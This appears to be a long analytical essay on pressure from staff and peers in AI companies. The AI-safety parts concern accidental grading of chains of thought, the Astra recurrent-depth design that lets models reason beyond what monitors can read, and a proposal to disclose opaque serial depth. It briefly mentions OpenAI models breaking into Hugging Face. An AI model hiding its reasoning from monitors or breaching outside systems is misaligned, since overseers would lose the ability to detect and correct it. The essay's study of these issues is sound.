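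Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems nobody can fully trust, thanked Anthropic for its openness but criticised it severely. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood estimates that a few hours' work should have exposed the problem in the earlier models. Staff could have inspected 100 random examples of what the scoring system received. If 8% contained the error, the chance that all 100 were clean was about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so the same check would have missed it about 99% of the time.

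The critique also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, but OpenAI had already made it. The company later built a program to scan its past training runs and found that it had graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The critics were among the best informed in the field, but they had no way of knowing this.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its report on accidentally grading models' chains of thought during RL. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that the draft lacked crucial information and that OpenAI added answers to all of the reviewer's most important questions. This concession was small, but it is hard to explain except as a response to the review, because OpenAI added the particular facts the reviewer had asked for.

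The reviewer mostly agreed that the training had done little damage, and thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining worry was about rare behaviour. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of those and lost points each time, only about 1 in 67,000 training episodes would have taught it to keep quiet. OpenAI's measurements could have missed an effect that small, but it might still have mattered because there was so much training. Readers can't easily judge this because the amount of training is a commercial secret. Redwood Research hoped to do more such reviews, so it had some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews.

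Neither company had to look for these errors or report them. A company that never scans its training runs has no errors to report, and will probably receive less criticism than one that scans and discloses what it finds. If peers want more disclosures, they have to criticize companies that don't check at least as harshly as companies that report errors.

### The argument over Astra

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with a technique called recurrent depth. A standard model passes each piece of text through its layers once, while a model with recurrent depth passes it through some of them repeatedly. If a 60-layer model runs 20 of its layers four times, each piece of text passes through 120 layers, so the model can do twice as many steps of reasoning before any of that reasoning appears as text. Studies have found that such designs can match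 standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that, if true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt had signed the 2025 position paper, and *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed it too.

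Pachocki and his colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki had a reasonable defence, because the position paper had asked companies to consider the effects of their designs without forbidding any. Adler's red line was mostly an expectation. Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

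Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Pachocki had a similar fear but blamed the press. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

A simple example shows how a report could start such a race. Suppose a company gains 5 if it and its rival both keep their models readable, 4 if it alone switches to an opaque design, 2 if both switch, and nothing if only the rival does. It should keep its models readable only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Even a false rumour would make switching the better choice if it cut that estimate from 80% to 50%. If switching alone were worth more than 5, which is possible given the savings on computing, trust would not be enough and the companies would need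 an enforceable agreement.

Some researchers were already trying to get companies to agree on limits. Mikita Balesni, who had led the 2025 paper with Korbak, was working at OpenAI on commitments to keep models monitorable, and said that board members and senior executives knew about this work. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October, the three wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking the Astra story and said the story had undermined the work on commitments. They still hoped for industry-wide coordination, and urged companies to avoid any development that made models harder to monitor.

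Limits on design would solve only part of the problem. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models also get better at reasoning without writing it down simply as they get better at predicting text. Further training can give them more control over what they write in the chain of thought. The researchers called their measures imperfect but expected monitoring to become harder as models improve. The results support Pachocki's statement in September that the difficulty would grow for reasons unrelated to architecture. Peers would find this cause awkward to criticize, since training a better model breaks no rule and every company is trying to do it.

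### What outsiders would need to see

Anyone can notice on launch day that a system card is missing, but outsiders can't find out whether a company graded chains of thought unless they see its training records or the company admits it. They can partly check a model's architecture by testing how well it reasons without writing out its steps. Greenblatt did something like this when he observed that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". But an impressive result could come from looped layers or from a better base model, so outsiders can learn from such a test that monitoring is getting harder, but not whether the company broke a promise.

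Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the Astra report, sets out what companies could disclose. The main measure is opaque serial depth, roughly the longest sequence of computing steps a model can take without producing readable text. Outside evaluators would verify each company's figures. Interviewing staff, and giving them a way to report false statements to the evaluators, might be enough to do this without seeing the designs. Companies would also test whether they could train a model to misbehave without the misbehavior showing in its chain of thought, and let outside experts see the full results. They would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability.

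Redwood Research admits that disclosing a model's depth would reveal some intellectual property. A rival could use it to guess a good deal about how the model's makers saved money. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to refuse, and it is hard to tell whether they are refusing for that reason or to avoid criticism.

Regulators and auditors may see more than peers do. Constantin noted that the EU's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request into a filing to the AI Office, though a filing helps other researchers only if someone publishes it. In the United States, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies in the White House accord agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Those companies include SpaceX, which released Grok 4.5 without a card. If the auditors examine only released models, a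 company could still spend months developing an opaque one before anyone outside knew. Redwood Research wanted the reports to include internal prototypes for this reason, and because a company can abandon a design more easily before building a product around it.

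## When has pressure backfired?

Most failed pressure leaves things roughly as they were. *Nature Machine Intelligence* launched despite a boycott, and Google kept its 2026 Pentagon contract. Occasionally it leaves people worse off than before they acted. In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. They won, which made it much harder for any later board to dismiss him. In 2019 Google employees objected to one member of an ethics council, and the company scrapped the whole council. Other protesters lost their jobs. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did so because they had spoken up.

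### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business. Its duty was to the non-profit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive. When it did, staff, investors and Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, got the decision reversed in five days.

- **Friday 17 November.** Four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. So did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki.
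- **Sunday 19 November.** Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.
- **Monday 20 November.** Staff published a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. One was Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.
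- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

Microsoft made the threat to resign believable. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one, and its chief technology officer said publicly that it would match their pay. Business Insider later reported that many of the employees did not want to work at Microsoft, so the threat may have been partly a bluff. Ignoring it would still have been very risky for the board, because OpenAI would have lost 30% of its staff if even a third of the 700 signers had left.

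Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy some of their equity at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if most of the staff left. Many signers admired Altman or feared losing years of work, so money may not have been what motivated them. But an employee who thought the board was right had to weigh that against what might have been the largest payment of their life.

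Business Insider also reported that long-serving employees had called colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him. She had lost her board seat because of the revolt, so she was not a neutral witness. Still, the threshold model suggests why the last signatures are weak evidence of what people believed. Once 600 of 770 people have signed, the remaining 170 stand out, and signing becomes the safer choice even for someone who disagrees.

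### Did staff remove a check or correct a mistake?

The staff had a good case that they were stopping four directors from wrecking the company for reasons the directors would not explain. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example, and they told Microsoft only minutes before the public announcement. Even Shear, whom they had just appointed, said that they had handled the removal very badly and that they had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

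Some of those reasons came out later. Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. So the staff had judged the decision without seeing much of the case for it, though that was largely the directors' fault.

A law firm's review for the new board ended in March 2024, and Altman regained his board seat. The Information described the investigation as exonerating him. According to OpenAI's slightly more balanced summary, the firm attributed his firing to a breakdown in trust and found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

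The directors may have used their power badly, and the revolt may also have weakened it. Their successors kept the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they had seen that the staff might respond within three days by threatening to leave, and that a wealthy partner might offer to hire them all. A director would now need a far stronger case and have to explain it to the staff almost at once.

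For anyone who only wanted Altman back, the letter was one of the most successful uses of staff pressure in the industry, although Microsoft and other investors had wanted him back too. He was still chief executive three years later. Whether the letter backfired depends on what else the signers cared about. Jan Leike publicly called on the board to resign that weekend. Six months later he left OpenAI, complaining that safety had lost out to products. By then, three of the four directors who had been willing to confront Altman were gone. They might not have helped Leike, but their departure left an employee in his position with fewer people to appeal to.

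### The ethics council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on difficult questions under its AI Principles, such as the use of facial recognition. The eight members were to meet four times that year. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

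More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and her organisation's positions on immigration and climate change. They argued that AI already tended to fail the groups she opposed, and that her appointment gave someone hostile to the people AI was most likely to harm influence over it. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

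Defenders of the council thought a company whose products reach people of all political views should hear from conservatives too. James wrote in The Washington Post that employees had treated her with hostility instead of talking to her. Bryson regretted losing a group she thought could have done useful work.

Critics replied that a range of opinions did not require including someone who, in their view, denied other people's rights. Floridi supported the council but called James's appointment a grave error and recommended that Google remove her. Other critics thought the council was mostly for show, because Google did not have to take its advice and four meetings a year would have left little time to examine a product properly.

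The petition got James off the council, but its signers had asked Google to replace one adviser, and the company closed the whole council instead. This probably suited management better than the alternatives. Removing only James would have angered conservatives and keeping her would have angered staff, while closing the council ended the argument without obliging Google to take anyone's advice.

Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, but it did not appoint a replacement council. It therefore had no such group to answer to when it dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025. The loss was modest, since a council with no veto would probably not have saved the ban. Its members could, however, have publicly asked Google to explain the decision. The petitioners might have lost less if they had named an acceptable replacement for James and asked Google to commit to keeping the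 council.

### The sit-ins over Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, Google employees who wanted the company to drop the contract occupied parts of its offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of its cloud business. They stayed for about ten hours, until police arrested nine of them.

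Google dismissed 28 people the next day and more the following week. The campaign group behind the protest put the total at about 50 and said some of them had only been standing nearby or talking to the protesters. Google said it had checked every case and that everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disruptive activity inside its buildings. Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

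Google understandably objected to the method, because employees can ignore a petition and carry on working but can't easily work in an office that protesters have taken over. The dismissed workers alleged illegal retaliation in a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects collective action by employees. It was unclear whether the law protected them, because it mainly covers action over pay and working conditions, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employers could dismiss workers who occupied a factory. Any of them who had only stood nearby had a much stronger case.

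The protesters did not win their demand, and Google could punish them with little loss to itself because it dismissed only about 50 of its roughly 180,000 employees. It could not realistically have dismissed the 20,000 people who joined the 2018 walkout. The campaign also lost people with what Granovetter calls low thresholds, meaning they were willing to act before many others did. The next protest would need people like them to start it.

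Dissent at Google continued despite fear of dismissal, though that fear may have encouraged safer methods. In May 2024, a month after the sit-ins, nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter against military contracts. Google didn't do what they asked, but there is no sign that it dismissed anyone for signing.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular. OpenAI initially said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

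OpenAI never published the details. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. On 9 October OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader told staff in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

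The three researchers replied in their open letter and in separate posts.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the non-profit investigating the Hugging Face attack | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
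| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, and that Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether the researchers broke rules that were clear at the time, and about why OpenAI dismissed them.

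Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. That is hard to reconcile with the company's account of repeated violations, unless it had reasons it didn't tell him. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody had raised with them. If so, they had no chance to defend themselves against the rumours. But outsiders who have heard mainly the researchers' version have reason to be careful about believing all of it.

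OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. In October it disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), some staff had raised concerns about its security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If security had been lax for years, tightening it was sensible. But employees used to a relaxed company may have broken the stricter rules without realising it. The researchers suggested this in their letter, complaining that conduct considered normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next.

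OpenAI's critics found the timing damning because the company had signed the White House accord on outside auditing only two days before the dismissals (Koch, 2026). Koch's article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with the whistleblower advocate Amber Scorah and Alex Turner, treated the episode as evidence that voluntary oversight lets a company share only what it likes. The three writers were hardly neutral, since all of them support whistleblowers and Turner had resigned from Google over its Pentagon contract. Still, OpenAI could have answered part of their criticism by publishing clear rules about what staff may tell an evaluator.

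The law probably gives the researchers little protection as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher, wrote on X that California protects employees who take concerns to the government or raise them inside the company, but not those who take them to private organisations or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, but said this didn't necessarily make the dismissals right, and he reserved judgement until more was known. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers".

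OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, another researcher, for allegedly leaking information. The Information noted that it wasn't clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that he had previously angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. He also said a company lawyer had asked him about his loyalty and what he had done during the board crisis of November 2023. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising security concerns.

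### Did outside evaluators lose access?

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. But on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations that would examine its systems from the inside, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI accepted Apollo even though Balesni, whom it had just dismissed, had been a founding member.

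METR's access should also be broader than before. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research only six days of access. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR would now study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo would have six people working inside the company for four months.

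The arrangement was still much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

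Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it means a worried employee can't speak to Apollo without OpenAI knowing, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance.

NPR quoted Korbak as calling Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but welcomed the programme because nobody had forced the company to accept such credible assessors. The dismissals probably don't explain all the restrictions, since any company would want some control when opening its most sensitive systems to outsiders. By early December, it was still unclear from public evidence whether OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers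 for the reasons it gave.

### Ordinary enforcement or a chilling effect?

Whether a dismissal is retaliation depends on the company's motive, not on whether it has a chilling effect on other staff. A company can enforce a confidentiality rule in good faith and still frighten its staff into silence, especially if they don't know exactly what the dismissed person did. It can also retaliate without frightening anyone, if colleagues are confident they could easily find other jobs.

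Good evidence of ordinary enforcement would include a written rule that existed before the conduct, a specific accusation that the employee could answer, and similar penalties for people who broke the same rule but had not criticised the company. Suppose 40 employees broke a confidentiality rule in one year, and ten of them were known critics. If the company dismissed five of the critics and three of the other 30, critics would have been five times as likely to lose their jobs, which would look suspicious unless their breaches were worse.

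The public knows that OpenAI dismissed three people, but not how many others broke the same rules or what happened to them. Safety researchers also talk to outside organisations more than most engineers do, so even a fair rule about outside contacts would catch them more often. An independent reviewer with access to OpenAI's investigation and its earlier disciplinary cases could settle much of this without publishing secrets.

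How openly employees dissent is an unreliable measure of how afraid they are, because dismissals can provoke protest as well as discourage it. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition after Timnit Gebru's departure. The April 2026 letter at Google attracted far fewer signatures than the Maven petition, but layoffs and closed internal channels could explain the drop just as well as the 2024 dismissals.

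It was too early to tell whether pressure had backfired at OpenAI. Former employees were still criticising the company in November, but it could no longer fire them. In the same month Pachocki, the chief scientist, and his colleagues published research showing that monitoring models would get harder, so staff could still publish unwelcome findings, at least when he was an author. Neither fact is much evidence of how a junior researcher would decide whether to contact METR.

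Earlier campaigns provide a better baseline. In March, Leo Gao and Aidan McLaughlin criticised OpenAI's Pentagon deal under their own names, and in July, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". If a similar letter now attracted far fewer signatures, or many more anonymous ones, that would suggest people had become more afraid. The new letter would have to ask for something management didn't want, because OpenAI's leaders supported the July letter and signing it took little courage.

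## How often does pressure work, and how could anyone know?

Nobody has measured how often pressure from staff or peers changes what an AI company does. Researchers have catalogued several hundred protests by technology workers, but mostly recorded what the workers did and why, not whether they got what they asked for. Surveys and laboratory experiments help a little, but they measure what people say they would do or how students behave when playing for small sums.

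### What the studies counted

Belfield's 2020 survey covered activism on autonomous weapons, on ethics and safety, and inside large companies. Belfield picked these areas as illustrations and did not try to list every campaign, so readers can learn little from the successes about how many other campaigns failed. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, objected that a few famous examples couldn't explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail.

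One study coded 150 actions from Collective Action in Tech, a public archive of protests by technology workers. Letters and petitions made up 73 of the 150, compared with 13 assemblies and 11 protest strikes. But the study did not code outcomes, and all three campaigns it examined closely succeeded. It took from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey the idea that workers need more power to win more expensive concessions. That is plausible, but testing it would require studying failed campaigns as well.

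Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, used an earlier version of the same archive, which they had built. Of more than 300 actions between 2010 and 2020, they found 25 that involved AI, ten of them against particular corporate contracts. They count people whose work an algorithm controls as AI workers, so their list includes shoppers for a grocery delivery app as well as Google engineers. In their account of how disputes escalate, someone identifies a harm, managers decide what to do about it, and workers who reject that decision may act together. This explains how protests start, but not how often they succeed.

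The same is true of *Unlikely Organizers*, by Tan, Natalia Luka and Emily Mazo. The paper examines why American technology workers have increasingly taken up labour organising, according to *JS Tan ILR Review Article*, an announcement from Tan's department, MIT DUSP.

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' ResistanceGuide* (Abdalla, 2025) searched more widely but at only two companies. It identified 153 actions, including some by individuals, in 11,859 newspaper articles about Google and Microsoft. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each accounted for 33, and legal action for 25. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common cause, with 43 actions. Opposition to war and support for Palestinians together accounted for 22.

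Abdalla argues that successes have become rarer because companies now retaliate more and sign contracts that staff pressure can't end. Pi and colleagues report, for example, that Google's Project Nimbus contract with Israel prevents the company from withdrawing its services. But Abdalla's data cover the types and causes of actions, not their results, so they can't show that the success rate fell.

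Abdalla also asked current and former employees who had taken part in protests to compare 37 kinds of action. Five completed the full exercise, repeatedly choosing the most and least effective of four options. They generally thought riskier actions had more impact (a correlation of 0.58). Quitting was an exception. They ranked it as the second riskiest group of actions but in the lower half for impact, which fits the poor record of protest resignations at OpenAI and Google.

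They ranked violence highest for both risk and impact. Their rankings were very consistent, but nobody compared them with what had happened in real disputes. Abdalla used the exercise to argue for a "radical flank", a faction with more extreme demands or tactics that makes moderates look reasonable. Such a faction need not be violent, and Abdalla acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Some studies found that radical flanks increased support for moderates, while another found that violent ones brought more repression. Boag and colleagues relied on research finding that nonviolent movements against oppressive governments were twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. Abdalla thinks that research has serious flaws. Most of this evidence comes from political movements, so it is a poor guide to what would influence a software company.

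Pi and colleagues did classify outcomes. They began with 87 disputes over AI systems and kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands. They sorted the results into four levels:

- **Individual:** someone harmed by a system receives compensation or gets a benefit restored.
- **System:** the institution repairs or withdraws the AI system.
- **Structural:** a law, company policy or wider practice changes.
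- **Minimal or unresolved:** little or nothing of substance changes.

One dispute can produce results at several levels. A company may, for example, change its policy without compensating anyone. Four disputes ended within a year, including one over the algorithm that set British students' exam grades in 2020. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could see who was responsible, and the institution had an easy alternative. The protests against Project Nimbus and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development achieved much less. The harms at issue were mostly in the future, and conceding would have damaged the companies' main interests.

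That pattern is useful, but the 43 disputes are a poor basis for estimating a success rate. The researchers were building a catalogue, so they sensibly stopped adding cases once new ones revealed no new kinds of tactics or outcomes. Many of the disputes were also lawsuits or public campaigns by people outside the profession.

These studies are also not independent of each other. Two use the same archive, and Project Maven appears in Belfield, Boag and colleagues, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, Abdalla, and Pi. Their figures for the Maven petition still differ, with 3,000 signatures in Belfield, 4,000 in Boag and colleagues, and 5,000 in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, probably because the figures come from different dates.

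### What researchers say they would do

In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Zhang's team also asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took on such work, with options ranging from avoiding the project to resigning.

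Only about 17% of the people invited took part. If none of the others were strongly opposed, the share strongly opposed among everyone invited would be about 10% instead of 58%. That assumption is extreme, but people who care about AI ethics may well be more willing to answer questions about it.

The answers also depend on whom researchers ask and what kind of military work they mention. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown University surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry for a 2020 report. Fewer than a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects. A manager might expect a revolt over any defence contract or hardly any trouble, depending on whether they relied on the conference survey or the Georgetown one. Both surveys are also too old to be a good guide to today's workforce, which has grown enormously since.

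Saying that one would resign is much easier than resigning. About 1,000 people at Google signed the April 2026 letter against classified military work, but by October only three had publicly said, under their own names, that they had resigned over the contract. The British survey that Belfield cited is slightly better evidence, because it asked whether people had already left a company over a harmful product. But people who left for several reasons may best remember the most principled one.

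### What happens when people can punish one another

Experiments can isolate the effect of peer punishment because the experimenter decides who can punish and records every choice. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money per round and could contribute any number of them to a shared project and keep the rest. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, whether or not they had contributed.

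If all four students contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 units. A student who free rides by keeping all 20 while the others contribute everything earns more, ending with 44, and the other three get 24 each.

In half the rounds, students could see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took three from the target. In the example, the three contributors could together spend five units to cut the free rider's earnings from 44 to 29, less than the 32 that person would have earned by contributing.

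The experimenters reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same person twice. Students still punished others, although they could not benefit later from the target's better behaviour. In the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters of students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units. In the last round without it, about three-quarters contributed five or fewer.

Punishment worked much less well in some other places. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), but kept each group together for ten rounds. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 units out of 20 in Boston to fewer than six in Athens. In some cities, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, participants often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Some may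 have been taking revenge for earlier punishment or resented being made to look bad. Where this was common, punishment did little or nothing to increase cooperation, and participants still had to pay for it. Punishing people who contributed as much or more was more common in societies with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against things like tax evasion.

Disagreement over military work could lead to something similar in AI research. A researcher who joins a weapons project may lose friends who oppose it, while one who refuses may lose friends among colleagues who consider the work patriotic. Both groups would think they were enforcing good behaviour, but the profession as a whole might not become more cooperative.

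These games also give the punisher an advantage that an engineer rarely has over an employer. The economists Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann varied how much each unit of punishment took from its target. When it took too little, cooperation still declined and punishment left people worse off. In another experiment, Nikiforakis let the targets retaliate. People became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. Companies can retaliate too, so the original experiments probably make pressure on employers look more effective than it is.

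### Protests that nobody recorded

Archives based on news reports miss campaigns that journalists didn't hear about or didn't think worth covering. Suppose staff at various companies run 100 campaigns and win 20. If newspapers report 15 of the 20 successes but only 20 of the 80 failures, the archive will contain 35 campaigns and show a success rate of 43%, more than double the true rate of 20%.

Public records can also undercount the cases where pressure worked. A manager may drop a project after respected engineers complain in private, and all of them may prefer not to publicise it. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), based on interviews with 29 technology workers involved in collective action, found that retaliation by employers was among the most common risks they experienced. That risk gives workers good reason to keep their efforts out of the press.

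Comparing two archives gives a rough idea of how many actions are missing from both. Abdalla found an overlap of about 40% with the Collective Action in Tech archive. If two lists of 100 actions share 40, and each list is an independent sample, the total number of actions is about 100 × 100 ÷ 40, or 250. Together the lists contain 160 different actions, so about 90 are missing from both. The real number could be higher, because both archives rely on newspapers and will tend to miss the same quiet disputes. It could also be lower, because Abdalla included individual actions that the other archive deliberately excludes.

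Successful deterrence would not appear in any archive. An executive who turns down a surveillance contract because of the protests at Google over Maven leaves no petition or reversed decision to record. In December 2016, technology workers began signing a pledge not to build a database of Muslims in the United States, which Donald Trump had said he would support. The pledge gathered 2,843 signatures, several large companies made similar promises, and the administration never pursued that particular policy. Boag and colleagues count this as a successful campaign. It may have been, but the companies gave up no existing business, and the administration might have dropped the idea anyway because of the legal obstacles.

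Companies' spending on resisting pressure may be better evidence of deterrence than their statements about it. Boag and colleagues note that in 2019 Google hired a consulting firm that advertised its success in helping employers avoid unions. Companies don't normally pay to prevent something they consider harmless, so the hire suggests that managers feared organised staff in general, though not that any particular petition had changed their minds.

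### How to tell whether staff pressure was decisive

Staff pressure was decisive if the company would have made a different decision without it. This is hard to establish even with good information, because several groups often press a company at once. In the hypothetical cases below, a company has a contract that earns $45 million in profit, and it drops the contract if keeping it would cost more than that in lost staff and customers.

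| Expected loss from staff | Expected loss from customers | Decision | Decision without staff pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | $25m | Drop the contract | Keep it |
| $50m | $50m | Drop the contract | Drop it |
| $5m | $50m | Drop the contract | Drop it |

In the first case, the company would have kept the contract if either staff or customers had not objected, so both groups were decisive. In the second, either group could have won alone, so neither was decisive. In the third, staff made no difference. In all three cases, outsiders would see a petition, angry customers and a cancelled contract.

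Public statements rarely settle whether pressure worked. A company that admits giving in to its staff invites another petition and worries its customers, while organisers need victories to recruit people for the next campaign. A statement is more convincing if it goes against the speaker's interests or if the speaker didn't expect it to become public, such as Greg Brockman's message to OpenAI staff about his political donations.

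Internal records would be much better evidence, especially if managers wrote them before anyone knew the outcome:

1. **A plan from before the petition.** A budget that included next year's revenue from the contract would show that managers expected to keep it. If they had already decided to let it expire, the petition came too late to matter.
2. **The papers for the decision.** These might estimate how many people would resign, or show that managers discussed only a fall in profits.
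3. **Personnel records.** A rise in resignations and rejected job offers that mentioned the contract would show that the threat was real and that managers could have known about it.
4. **The customer's correspondence.** A government department might have been planning to cancel the contract itself.

Timing is most useful for identifying which pressure worked when the pressures arrive separately. If managers reverse their plan after a staff petition but before journalists, customers or legislators get involved, pressure from staff is the most likely cause. The details of a concession can also point to its cause, as when OpenAI added facts that Redwood Research had requested to its report on training errors.

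Without internal records, researchers could compare similar contracts. If companies drop 30 of every 100 contracts that staff petition against, and 20 of every 100 similar contracts without a petition, the petitions probably account for about ten of the 30. Organisers who claimed each of the 30 as a victory would be wrong about most of them, though each claim might be reasonable on its own. The comparison works only if the two groups are alike, and they may not be, because staff tend to object to controversial contracts, which managers may already have doubts about.

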